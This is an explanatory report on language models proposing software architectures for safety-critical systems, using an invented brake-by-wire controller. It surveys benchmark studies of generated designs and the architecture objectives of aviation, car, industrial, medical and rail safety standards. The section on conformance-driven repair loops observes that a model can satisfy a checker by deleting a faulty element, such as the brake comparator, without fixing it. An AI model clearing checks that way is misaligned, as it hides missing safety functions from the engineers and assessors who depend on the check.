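# AI-generated software architecture in safety-critical systems: what assurance and certification require

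## Software architecture, safety standards and AI design tools

The architecture of a program consists of its components, the interfaces between them, and the rules for how they share processors, memory, time and data. In aircraft, cars, medical devices, railways and industrial plants, much of the software is safety-related, meaning its failure can contribute to injury, death or comparable harm. Before such a product goes into service, its developers have to satisfy an assessor or an authority that it is safe enough. They have to account for the architecture early because nearly everything else depends on it. Some engineers now ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, to propose an architecture instead of working it out themselves. A generated architecture is one whose structure or design decisions came wholly or partly from such a model. The product itself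 may contain only conventional software, with the model used only during design.

### What an architecture settles

NASA's *SWE-057*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, describes the architecture as the earliest design decisions, which are difficult and costly to change later. Elsewhere in the handbook, NASA quotes Garlan and Lattanze's statement that "architecture is design, but not all design is architectural." For example, architects decide that a wheel-speed component sends its reading to a brake component every 10 milliseconds. The data type of that reading and the algorithm that computes it belong to detailed design.

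Software architects decide what each component does and what may pass between components through their interfaces. In safety-related software, they also decide the partitioning, which is the enforced separation of programs that run on one computer. *Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems* (Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues, 2013) describes partitions as a way to contain faults in space and time. Each partition has its own protected memory and a fixed budget of processor time, and the computer enforces both while the software runs. A faulty logging program therefore cannot overwrite the brake program's data or use up its processor time.

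Redundancy means providing a second component that can take over if the first fails, or whose output can disagree with the first's. *电子机械制动加速上车，安全性仍是首要挑战* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports that one supplier's brake-pedal sensor measures the pedal by both eddy currents and the Hall effect, so that the car can still drive normally after a failure. Monitoring means adding a component to detect faults in another. Some mechanisms, such as lockstep operation, do both. *AMC 20-193* (2022), a European aviation text on multicore processors, describes lockstep operation as two or more processor cores running the same software on the same inputs so that the system can compare their outputs.

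The remaining element is timing, which covers how often each component runs, in what order, and by when it must finish. Timing depends on how components share resources. As *AMC 20-193* notes, programs on different cores can try to use the same resource at the same time, and one then has to wait.

### Why errors here surface late and cost more

A coding error makes a component depart from its specification, so testing the component against that specification has a fair chance of exposing the error. An architectural error can exist even when every component meets its specification. Feiler and colleagues give the example of engineers who move virtual machines between processors to balance the workload, which may put two redundant channels on the same hardware. Both channels still work and pass their tests, but they are no longer physically redundant, so the reliability prediction made earlier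 in the project no longer holds.

Running software without errors is weak evidence that it is safe, because a missing provision for failure stays invisible until something fails. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), 85.3% of the construction-safety scripts written by language models ran without error, but only 16.0% contained basic error handling. Those were small scripts, not architectures, but the same problem applies to large designs.

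Estimates of how much more it costs to correct a software error late vary too widely to support a fixed multiplier, and the evidence is weaker than engineers tend to assume. Drawing on studies published between 1981 and 2004, Feiler and colleagues attribute 35% of the errors in embedded safety-critical software to requirements and another 35% to architecture design. They add that 80% of all errors go undiscovered until system integration or later, and that a late correction can cost as much as 300 to 1,000 times an immediate one. The estimate from SAVI, an aerospace programme for integrating models of a system before building it, is 16 to 100 times.

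Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the effect to one 1981 textbook and its related works, and did not find the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The median time to resolve a design defect was 11 minutes when developers caught it in design review, 17 in integration testing and 14 in acceptance testing. However, all 171 projects followed one disciplined development method, the data stop at delivery, and the analysis does not account for the severity of defects. The paper also cites a safety-critical missile defence system with a million lines of code, in which design changes, including architectural ones, took about twice the effort of changes to code and tests. A factor of two therefore has some support for systems like that one, but no argument should rely on a factor of a thousand.

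AI agents may lower the cost of reworking the code. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent removed a core architectural rule from a codebase of 717,000 lines, changing 189 files in three days for $2,430 in model costs. Even then, a defect in the written specification could be fixed by editing a paragraph, while fixing the same defect after code generation required a set of interdependent changes. Changing the architecture of a certified product also means revisiting the analyses, tests and reviews that relied on the old structure, even if changing the code is cheap.

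### Hazards, integrity levels and the order of work

Safety engineers begin with what can hurt people. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, takes its basic definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Harm is injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. For a car's brakes, one hazard is that the car does not slow when the driver presses the pedal, and another is that it brakes hard without being commanded to.

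Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that each follows deterministically from a cause, such as a design error, and will recur under the same conditions until someone removes that cause. Methods that estimate failure rates for ageing hardware work poorly for such failures, so the standards mostly grade the strictness of the development work instead, and this grade is called the integrity level.

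| Scheme | Field | Grades, strictest first | What determines the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL | Aviation | A to E | How severe the failure would be for the aircraft and its occupants |
| ASIL | Cars | D to A | Severity of the harm, exposure to the situation, and how well the driver could control it |
| SIL | Industry | 4 to 1 | How much risk reduction the safety function has to deliver |

A is the strictest grade in aviation but the mildest in cars, where D is the strictest. ASIL D applies only where severity, exposure and lack of control are all in their highest class. A stricter grade requires more evidence. Feiler and colleagues note that under DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aviation software standard DO-178C, Level B software needed tests that took every decision in the code both ways. Level A also needed tests showing that each condition in a decision could change the outcome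 by itself.

Developers usually begin with hazard analysis, then write safety requirements, design the architecture, work out the detailed design, write the code, and test single components, the integrated software and finally the whole system. The *DO-178C Technical Briefing* from LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, describes the early steps in aviation. Developers analyse how the system could contribute to failures of the aircraft, derive an assurance level from the severity of those failures, and allocate that level to the subsystems. The level determines which objectives the software has to meet. In practice the steps overlap. NASA has its projects draft the architecture while they are still scoping requirements and fix a baseline at the preliminary design review. Design choices also create new requirements. For example, if an architect adds a component that compares two signals, someone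 has to specify how far the signals may differ.

Verification and validation take place throughout the sequence. Verification shows that a work product meets the requirements it was built from, and validation shows that those requirements are right for safe use. A design can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. For example, if a requirement gives a brake 100 milliseconds to respond, verification shows that the design responds in that time, and validation shows that 100 milliseconds is soon enough.

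### Who judges the result

Up to three parties assess the system, depending on the industry. An internal assessor works for the developer's company but is independent of the project. A certification body is an outside organisation that examines the product or the process against a standard and issues a certificate. A regulator, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether the product may enter service. Developers give these parties evidence. In several industries, they organise it as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

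EASA's *AMC 20-115D*, a text on assurance for airborne software, describes the guidance in DO-178C as objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The guidance runs from planning to liaison with the certification authority. Under NASA's more specific handbook instructions, assurance staff analyse whether the design isolates safety-critical elements and data from the rest, and whether the architecture meets the safety requirements. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1*, a 1982 circular that later versions have replaced, offered its analytical methods to supplement, not replace, the judgment of certification staff.

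### How a language model comes to propose a design

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An engineer gives it a prompt that may contain requirements, interface documents and a list of available hardware. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the system picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The resulting text is the design, which may be prose, a table, or statements in a modelling language that other software can analyse or draw as a diagram. Because picking a token usually involves chance, the same prompt can produce different designs. Current systems also write out intermediate reasoning and can call other programs, including timing analysers. Unless a system calls such a program, a statement such as "worst-case latency 40 ms"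 may be only a plausible continuation of the text, not based on any measurement or timing analysis.

Engineers use that text in different ways. They may ask only for options, such as several ways to arrange a monitor, and take one or none. They may also have the model draft a whole design, which an engineer then reworks. Santilli et al. (2026), in *SAKE*, cite an experiment by Cervantes and colleagues in which language models produced architectures close to the solutions of an established design method, though people still had to watch for invented details and muddled levels of abstraction. A project may also adopt a generated design unchanged. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes a case close to this, in which no person reviewed the code the agent wrote to make the structural change.

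The boundary between drafting and adopting is unclear. An engineer who approves a forty-page draft unchanged has adopted it, even if the project plan calls the step drafting. Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, would rule out adoption without human control. They start from the premise that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents for safety-critical systems, and they want a human to be responsible for every engineering decision.

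### AI as a design tool and AI inside the product

Most writing on AI and safety concerns AI that operates in the finished product. TR 5469 distinguishes three cases in its scope. AI may carry out a safety-related function, as when a neural network recognises a pedestrian and triggers the brakes. Conventional safety functions may guard equipment that an AI controls. Or developers may use AI to design and develop safety-related functions, which is the only case that covers generated architectures. The difference matters to an assessor because AI in the product keeps receiving new inputs for as long as the product is in use, while a generated design is a fixed document that people can read, analyse and reject before the system operates. Tool qualification addresses how far they may rely on the tool without checking all its output.

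ISO/IEC also sort applications by usage level. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI that operates within the safety-related system, and B1 and B2 are for AI that developers use only during development. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that influences it indirectly, and D is for AI that has no influence on it. B1 applies where "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible", and B2 applies where it is not. The most natural reading is that this test concerns the function being developed. A brake controller that acts by itself would then fall under B1 whether the model had suggested two options or written the entire design, so the levels would not measure how much design work an engineer had delegated to the model.

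TR 5469 is informative and sets no binding requirements. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some forbid it. Its planned successor, TS 22440-1, will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN. The specification's scope also adds the use of AI in verification to its use in design and development. The series is unfinished, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the volume of application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

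### The brake example

The worked calculations use one invented example, an electronic controller for a car's brakes, but the setting is real. Fully electromechanical brakes have no hydraulic lines, and a supplier's research director asked in 第一财经 how anyone can guarantee that they work in every condition without a mechanical or hydraulic backup. China's 2025 standard for car brakes, GB 21670-2025, sets requirements for system failure and degraded operation. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has adopted amendments to its car-brake regulation, No. 13-H, for systems that run on stored electrical energy, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a German dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade concluded from a hazard analysis that a purely electromechanical system must guarantee at least low decelerations at ASIL D.

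The invented controller is a brake-by-wire unit, in which the pedal has no mechanical or hydraulic connection to the wheels and software converts the pedal's position into braking force. Its integrity level is ASIL D. It must respond to the pedal within 100 milliseconds, and it must detect a fault and bring the brakes into a safe condition within 50 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds and 1.4 metres in 50.

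An engineer gives these requirements to a language model and asks for an architecture. The model proposes two channels, A and B. Each reads the pedal signal, filters out electrical noise and calculates the braking force. A comparator, which checks the two results against each other, runs on its own processor core. Both channels take their timing from the same clock oscillator and use the same signal-filter library.

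## What language models produce when asked for an architecture

The design in the brake example came from one request and one answer, and engineers seldom stop there. In *Using LLMs in Software Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 3,217 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 291 dealt with software design and contained 376 design tasks. The 52 tasks in which developers wanted help with the overall structure of a system took a median of 11 rounds of question and answer, and none ended after the first round. Tasks about design patterns, which are named and well-documented solutions to recurring problems, took a median of two. Wang and colleagues link the longer exchanges to project-specific constraints, which the developer has to explain before the model can account for them.

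Half of the architecture tasks began with a question about design knowledge, such as how a certain approach works, so developers in this sample seem to have explored options more often than they handed over a whole design. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 65 practitioners in June 2025. Of these, 22 valued the models for catching design flaws early, 32 complained about long answers, and 28 complained about code that did not run without correction. Only eight mentioned that answers suffer badly when context is missing, but all eight had more than five years of experience. Since 29 of the 65 had that much experience, chance alone is unlikely to explain this, although the subgroups are too small to generalise from. Both samples are self-selected (1,130 people received the survey), and Wang and colleagues warn that they may not represent developers in regulated fields.

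### From requirements to a diagram

Marini and Krus (2026), in *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models*, tested how the contents of the prompt affect the design. They asked five models for the architecture of a search-and-rescue drone that lifts people out of floods, written in PlantUML, a text notation that a program can draw as a diagram. Each model received four prompts of increasing length. The shortest, at 127 tokens, contained only the question. The second added a role, a mission description and modelling rules. The third added templates, which are short pieces of PlantUML showing subsystems with their ports (connection points) and the flows between them. The longest, at 20,555 tokens, added reference material on earlier floods and rescue equipment. Marini and Krus then checked each design against a list of 32 expected elements. The number missing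 was as follows:

| Model | Question only | Rules added | Templates added | References added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 10 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Adding rules alone increased the omissions for three of the five models, and adding templates then removed nearly all of them for the same three. Marini and Krus ran each combination only once, so a difference of two or three elements may be chance, but a fall from 15 to zero is less likely to be. However, the templates already showed the kinds of subsystem the engineers expected, so the models were partly filling in a structure they had been given. If the engineers had forgotten a monitor, it would have been missing from the templates and probably from the checklist too.

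The order of the material also matters, because language models use text in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than text at the start or end, as Liu and colleagues documented in 2024. Marini and Krus therefore put the rules first and the templates last. If an engineer pastes in a long requirements document, the design may reflect its opening pages better than a timing limit halfway through.

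Instead of sending prompts by hand, an engineer can use an agent framework, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, often with tools and a different role each time. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts one such framework, MetaGPT, so that the model acts first as a requirements analyst, then as architect, reviewer and refiner. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) describes another, SysMLAgent, which plans the work, then writes, validates and repairs the design. The same paper warns that a model can misread the engineer's intent when a request is ambiguous. A validator that checks only the notation cannot detect this error.

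Engineers can also ask for the design in other notations. UML is the standard family of diagrams for software. SysML v2 is a newer language for describing whole systems, with a text form that models can write directly. AADL is a language for real-time embedded systems. As *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) explains, AADL distinguishes software components, such as threads, from the processors, memory and buses they run on. The choice of notation affects what a reviewer can check. In a sketch of boxes and arrows, the brake comparator's separate processor core may appear only as a word in a label. In AADL, the core can be a separate component, and analysis software can identify what else runs on it.

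When the output is in a formal language, a tool can reject it and send the errors back to the model. LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, built such a loop around a SysML v2 checker that engineers use in industry. After each version, a script combines the original request, the current version and the checker's errors into a new prompt, and the model tries again until the checker reports no errors. LaVoie and colleagues ran 151 requests through four models, which gave 604 cases. The checker accepted 51% of the first versions, 84% after one repair, 94% after two and all 604 after at most seven. It accepted 83% of the first versions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 39% and 42% from each of the other three models.

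LaVoie and colleagues found no failures in 604 cases, which puts the true failure rate for requests like these below 1 − 0.05^(1/604), or about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to acceptance by the checker, because they did not test whether the accepted designs met their requirements. One request described a blood glucose meter that must warn its user when the battery runs out, and a well-formed design without any warning could have passed. The stopping rule adds another risk, because an error can be cleared by deleting the faulty line instead of correcting it. If the brake comparator referred to a signal that did not exist, a version without the comparator would pass the checker, and no other step in the loop would detect that it was missing.

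### Components and connections

Judging the quality of a design is harder than checking its notation. In *ArchBench*, Adnan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe that most benchmarks for language models measure whether code works, and that architecture tasks remain poorly specified and hard to compare. Li and colleagues compared generated designs with ones that people had drawn. They collected 68 projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from GitHub, each with a requirements specification and an architecture diagram. They gave the specifications to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, using each model on its own and inside three agent frameworks. Of the 1,088 resulting designs, 866 were valid PlantUML.

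The models were fairly good at identifying components but far worse at reproducing the connections between them. Depending on the model and framework, the generated designs included counterparts for between 67% and 85% of the components in the human diagrams. Li and colleagues scored the connections with F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of generated connections that also appear in the human diagram, and R is the share of the human diagram's connections that the model reproduced. A perfect match scores 1. The best of the 16 combinations scored 0.18, and GPT-5 on its own scored 0.08. If a human diagram of the brake controller had 10 connections and a model drew 20, of which two matched, P would be 0.1, R would be 0.2 and F1 would be 0.13, which would have ranked fourth among the 16.

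These scores make the models look worse than they are. Li and colleagues had only one human diagram per project and counted any connection absent from it as an error, though they acknowledge that two different structures can both be reasonable. Some of the 23,820 connections counted as invented (39% of all structural errors) are therefore probably reasonable. The missing connections are better evidence of the models' failures. Li and colleagues examined 233 of them by hand and found that 72% followed at least partly from the specification, while the other 28% had no basis in it. Even when they counted only connections that a reader could derive directly from the specification, F1 reached only about 0.11. This weakness matters for safety-related software because faults spread along connections, and a single wrong one can join two channels that should be separate.

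The designs also covered requirements unevenly. As scored by a language model, they addressed 67% of all requirements in the course projects and 70% in the GitHub projects, but only 49% and 58% of the requirements that should shape the architecture most. The model's scoring was rough. When three people rated a sample of the designs for quality on a five-point scale, the model's rating was within one point of their consensus 73% of the time. The direction of the gap is still worrying, because response-time limits and fault handling would be among the requirements with lower coverage.

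Agent frameworks did not reliably help. With GPT-5, MetaGPT raised the share of valid designs from 90% to 96%, but the judge's scores fell from 3.9 to 3.3 for completeness and from 2.6 to 2.1 for traceability. The model evidently did not review effectively when given the role of reviewer.

### Different designs from the same requirements

Each of those designs came from a single attempt. Iftikhar and Rausch (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, measured how much the answer changes when an engineer repeats or rewords the request. They described a hospital billing program and a network of weather sensors in three wordings each. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered every wording ten times under each of three prompting methods, producing 540 designs. The first method gave only the task, the second added design rules, and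 the third also added examples of better and worse designs. Each design was a UML class diagram, which shows the types of object in a program and how they relate. Class diagrams are closer to detailed design than to architecture in the sense used here, but the sensitivity to wording is relevant to both.

Rewording the task could change the result a great deal. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received only the task, its F1 for the sensor network's concrete classes (the ones a program creates objects from) was 0.63 with one wording and about 0.10 with each of the other two. Its results changed little when the same wording was repeated. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results varied between wordings and also between runs of the same wording, with the number of classes and relationships changing from run to run. GPT-4o mini's results hardly varied in either case.

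Iftikhar and Rausch summarise this in a stability index, 1 / (1 + σ²prompt + σ²run), where the σ² terms are the variances between prompt wordings and between runs. GPT-4o mini scored 1 under every method, Gemini about 0.91, and Claude 0.77 with the task alone and 1 with either kind of guidance. If these are variances of scores between 0 and 1, the index cannot fall much below two thirds, so 0.77 is worse than it looks.

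Stability was also a poor guide to quality. GPT-4o mini, the most stable model, reproduced none of the expected relationships in the billing program when given only the task. The sensor network called for the Observer pattern, in which components register with a source and receive its updates, but none of the 270 sensor designs used it, regardless of model or method. Ten matching designs from ten runs of a prompt show that the model is repeatable, but all ten may contain the same mistake.

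Engineers can reduce the variation between runs by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Iftikhar and Rausch used 0.5, while Li and colleagues used 0, at which the system always picks the most probable token. A lower temperature does not make the design less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Two designs can also contain every required component and still differ in structure. For each of the two longest prompts in the drone study, both Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a design with no missing elements, so a reviewer with only the checklist would have passed all four. But Claude's design had 108 connections with one prompt and 74 with the other, and Kimi's had 109 and 82.

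### Types of failure and where they show

Six types of failure matter once a generated architecture has passed a notation check. The brake controllers in the table are variants of the invented example.

| Failure | What it could look like in the brake example | Is it visible in the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent interfaces | Channel A sends the braking force in newtons, and the comparator expects a percentage | Partly. A tool can find unconnected ports, but it can find a wrong unit only if the design states the units |
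| Invented parts | The design includes a network gateway that no requirement calls for | The part is visible, but the lack of a reason for it is not |
| Missing requirements | No component enforces the 50-millisecond limit for handling a fault | Only by comparison with the requirements |
| Different designs from the same input | A second run puts the comparator on the same core as channel A | Only by comparison across runs and wordings |
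| Unstated assumptions | Both channels depend on the shared clock never failing | No |
| A familiar pattern that does not fit the hazard | The comparator switches off both channels when they disagree | No. The design looks conventional |

Interface errors are the easiest of these to catch, and there can be many of them. In one of the drone designs, GPT-OSS 20B defined 38 ports and connected none of them. Missing requirements are harder to catch, partly because a requirement can appear in a diagram without affecting the design. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose specification requires reliable calls to a payment service. A sound design would include a time limit and a retry, while a weak one would only add a vague label. A box marked "fault detection, 50 ms" in the brake design could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

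Where the requirements leave something out, the model fills the gap with an unstated assumption. The brake design shows one clock feeding both channels but omits the condition under which that arrangement is acceptable, so a reviewer has to know to ask for it. The engineer is partly responsible, since a person who leaves the clock out of the requirements has also made an assumption. But a human designer can usually explain the choice when asked, whereas a model generates new text that may not match how the design came about.

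The last type is probably the most dangerous, and none of these studies measured it directly. In a standard arrangement of two channels with a comparator, the comparator can detect that the channels disagree, but not which of them is right. Switching both off is reasonable when the hazard is unwanted braking, but it causes the failure the design should prevent when the hazard is that the car does not slow. The nearest evidence concerns patterns in ordinary software. In the shop illustration, the weak design also contains popular infrastructure, such as the message system Kafka, that nothing in the specification supports. Iftikhar and Rausch conclude from the absent Observer pattern that models depend on how strongly the text hints at a pattern, and do poorly when they must infer it from how the system behaves. Hazards depend largely on how the system behaves, so the same weakness would be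 serious here, but this is an inference.

### How far the results carry over

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments. The most recent models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and the study of wording used three older ones. No comparable results were found for the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models would probably make fewer notation errors and omit fewer components, since both kinds of error varied strongly with the model. They are less certain to improve on connections. Stronger models showed no obvious gain in the comparison by Li and colleagues, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each used alone, scored 0.08, slightly below DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.11.

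A more capable model also cannot recover a fact that the requirements omit. It could detect the gap and prompt an engineer for the fact, but none of the four experiments provided an engineer to answer. The experiments may therefore understate what a careful engineer gets from a long conversation. Li and colleagues also note that their specifications were more complete than early requirements usually are, so the experiments may show better results than a hurried engineer would get.

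The test systems were also small and mostly had little to do with safety. The human diagrams in the comparison had an average of 16 components and 12 connections. The rescue drone comes closest to a safety-related product, and its checklist included safety equipment such as a parachute, but it was a concept study. Marini and Krus checked whether parts were present and connected, not whether the drone would stay safe when one of them failed. None of the four experiments scored partitioning or timing, which much of the safety argument for a brake controller would depend on. A manufacturer could reasonably use the types of failure as a starting list for its own checks, but the percentages are weak evidence of what its own model and prompts would produce.

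For safety-related design, *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes a pipeline for car software that restricts the model's output with event chains, which are structured descriptions of what triggers what, in which order and with which data. Before deployment, the pipeline checks the code against the architectural constraints in Part 6 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. The paper justifies these restrictions on the grounds that models invent signals and violate interfaces, which matches the failures in the general studies.

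For AADL, researchers have mostly worked with existing designs. *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* uses a language model to match the components of 64 existing AADL models to standard structures. *Mining Architectural Models in the Wild* (2026) provides 1,115 validated AADL models and cites a 2025 conference paper on using language models to write AADL for safety-critical software.

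As of December 2026, no known published experiment has had a language model propose an architecture for a real safety-related product and an independent assessor judge that architecture against the product's hazards.

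## What any safety-related architecture must be shown to satisfy

Developers seeking certification for an AI-generated architecture must demonstrate the same properties as for one designed by an engineer. In aviation, DO-178C expresses these properties as objectives. Their number depends on the software's level, and Level E has none. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D.

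### Six objectives in aviation

*Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a technical guide from the programming-tool vendor AdaCore, distinguishes high-level requirements, which define the behaviour of the complete software and do not depend on its architecture, from low-level requirements, which define what each component in the architecture does. The guide counts 31 objectives for reviews and analyses across the whole process, six of which concern the architecture. The last column below applies these six to the brake example, as though it were an aircraft system.

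| Objective | Levels | A question for the brake design |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with high-level requirements | A, B, C | Does anything in the structure prevent a response within 100 milliseconds? |
| Consistent | A, B, C | Do both channels send the comparator the braking force in the unit it expects? |
| Compatible with the target computer | A, B | Does the processor have a core to spare for the comparator? |
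| Verifiable | A, B | Can a tester make the two channels disagree on purpose? |
| Conforms to design standards | A, B, C | Does the design stay within the company's limits on complexity? |
| Partitioning integrity | A, B, C, D | Can a fault in channel A alter channel B's memory? |

The levels in the table come from several accounts of the standard. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) lists compatibility with requirements, consistency and conformity to standards among the objectives for a Level C system. Level B adds verifiability and compatibility with the target computer, as Holloway and Graydon (2018) show in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA that reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), partitioning integrity applies even at Level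 D.

Level D developers must still produce an architecture, because otherwise nobody would know which partitions exist. But they need not review it for consistency or compatibility. At that level, EASA does not include the design description in the data that define the approved product.

The objective that an architecture be compatible with the high-level requirements means only that it must not conflict with them, not that it must provide for every one. Completeness is not among the six objectives. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C expects every document used as evidence to be complete, but no objective directly requires developers to show this, even for the requirements. This gap matters for generated designs because missing connections were a prominent failure when Li and colleagues compared such designs with human ones. A reviewer who checks only the connections shown in a design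 could overlook the missing ones.

Consistency concerns the data and control that pass between components. AdaCore describes an interface as having several levels: the names and types of the parameters, any other data the component reads or writes, the function it performs, and sometimes a limit on time or memory. Two components can match in names and types but differ at the other levels. For example, if one component uses newtons and the other uses a percentage, the mismatch stays hidden if both values are plain numbers. To prevent a similar mistake, AdaCore gives miles and kilometres different types, so the compiler rejects a program that mixes them.

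At Levels A and B, reviewers also look for conflicts between the architecture and the hardware, for example over start-up, synchronisation or interrupts. At Levels C and D, developers may not find such a conflict until they test the finished program on the target computer, when the architecture is harder to change.

At Level A, someone other than the designer must confirm the architecture's compatibility with the requirements, its consistency and its partitioning. The independent checks that Holloway and Graydon list for Level B do not include a review of the architecture. An engineer could therefore prompt a model for a Level B architecture and review it alone without missing an objective.

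An architecture can meet all six objectives and still be unsafe. DO-178C addresses correctness, meaning that the software does what its requirements specify. Holloway and Graydon argue that correct software is safe under DO-178C only because a separate system safety process supplies requirements that cover the hazards. A brake comparator that switches off both channels when they disagree could therefore pass every architecture review if no high-level requirement calls for braking to continue after a fault.

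### The standards for cars, industry, medical devices and rail

IEC 62304 covers medical device software, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers rail software. The table compares them with ISO 26262-6 for cars and IEC 61508-3 for industry. Publishers sell these standards, and the table paraphrases them. The clause numbers for cars, medical devices and rail need to be checked against the licensed editions before they are cited.

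| Standard | Required content of the architecture | Required techniques | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262-6:2018 (cars), clause 7 | Components and interfaces, order of execution, timing and data flow, with upper limits for processor time, memory and communication | Principles graded by ASIL, such as small components, narrow interfaces, few interrupts and isolated memory | Architectural design specification, safety analysis, analysis of dependent failures, verification report |
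| IEC 61508-3 (industry), clause 7.4.3 and Table A.2 | Division into elements, whether each is new or already exists, and how software and hardware interact | List graded by integrity, including error-detecting codes, diverse monitors and modular design | Architecture description, integration test specification, verification report |
| IEC 62304:2006 with its 2015 amendment (medical), clause 5.3 | Software items and their interfaces, the needs of any bought-in software, and in Class C the segregation that controls risk | No graded list | Documented architecture and a record of its verification |
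| EN 50716:2023 (rail), clause 7.3 and Table A.3 | Components, their interfaces and integrity levels, and interaction with hardware | List graded by SIL, including defensive programming and fully defined interfaces | Architecture, interface and design specifications, verification report |

The car, industrial and rail standards have developers choose techniques from graded lists and justify leaving out any that is strongly recommended. The medical standard leaves the choice of technique to the manufacturer. It sorts software into Classes A to C by the harm a failure could cause, and Class A software needs no documented architecture.

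IEC 61508 relies heavily on its lists of techniques. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of Part 3, engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but they may treat the target failure rate for a safety function as achieved once they have met all the requirements. The lowest rate the standard allows for one system in continuous use is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. IEC bases the requirements for avoiding systematic faults on industry experience and judgement, and most of that experience presumably comes from designs made by people. If AI models make different kinds of errors, the same techniques may justify less confidence, and nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

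The draft also moves the analysis of software failures out of the functional safety assessment and into architectural design. A team following it would have to work out how a generated structure can fail before settling on it, while it is still easy to reject.

### Freedom from interference

ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference as the absence of cascading failures between components that could violate a safety requirement. Developers usually want it because it saves them from developing every component to the same ASIL. Suppose the brake controller also runs a diagnostic logger with no safety role. The team must either develop the logger to ASIL D, like the brake software, or show that its failures cannot cause the brake software to fail. Every unnecessary component that a model adds to the processor, such as a network gateway, adds to this work.

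Components can interfere through memory when one writes into another's data or overflows its own stack. A memory protection unit, a circuit that blocks access outside permitted addresses, prevents much of this. As evidence, developers can provide the memory map, the unit's settings, and tests in which a component attempts a forbidden write. In the brake design, both channels use the same signal-filter library. If the library shares its working values between them, channel A can overwrite values that channel B needs. Giving each channel its own copy prevents this, although a bug in the library's code would still affect both.

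Interference in time is harder to see in a diagram. Suppose the comparator runs every 10 milliseconds, waits for three disagreements in a row before acting, and then needs 15 milliseconds to bring the brakes into a safe condition. In the worst case, a fault appears just after a comparison, so the third disagreement comes 30 milliseconds later and the brakes are safe after 45. That leaves 5 milliseconds of the 50 allowed. The comparator has its own core, but the cores may share memory, and the design breaks its limit if programs on the other cores can delay the comparator by more than 5 milliseconds in total. The evidence includes a worst-case execution time analysis that allows for this contention, a schedule analysis, and tests that load the shared memory as heavily as possible.

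Messages between components can arrive late, out of order, twice, altered or not at all. The usual protection is a counter and a checksum in each message, with a time limit at the receiver, and developers test it by injecting each fault. A checksum's protection depends on its length, which a generated diagram doesn't show if it only labels the link "protected". Suppose a channel sends the comparator 100 messages a second and electrical noise randomly corrupts one in a million. That makes 360,000 messages and 0.36 corruptions per hour. An 8-bit checksum misses about one random corruption in 256, or 0.0014 per hour. If every miss were dangerous, this would be more than a million times IEC's limit of 10⁻⁹. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion, or roughly 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. These figures are only a rough guide, because real corruption is not fully random and many misses would be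 harmless.

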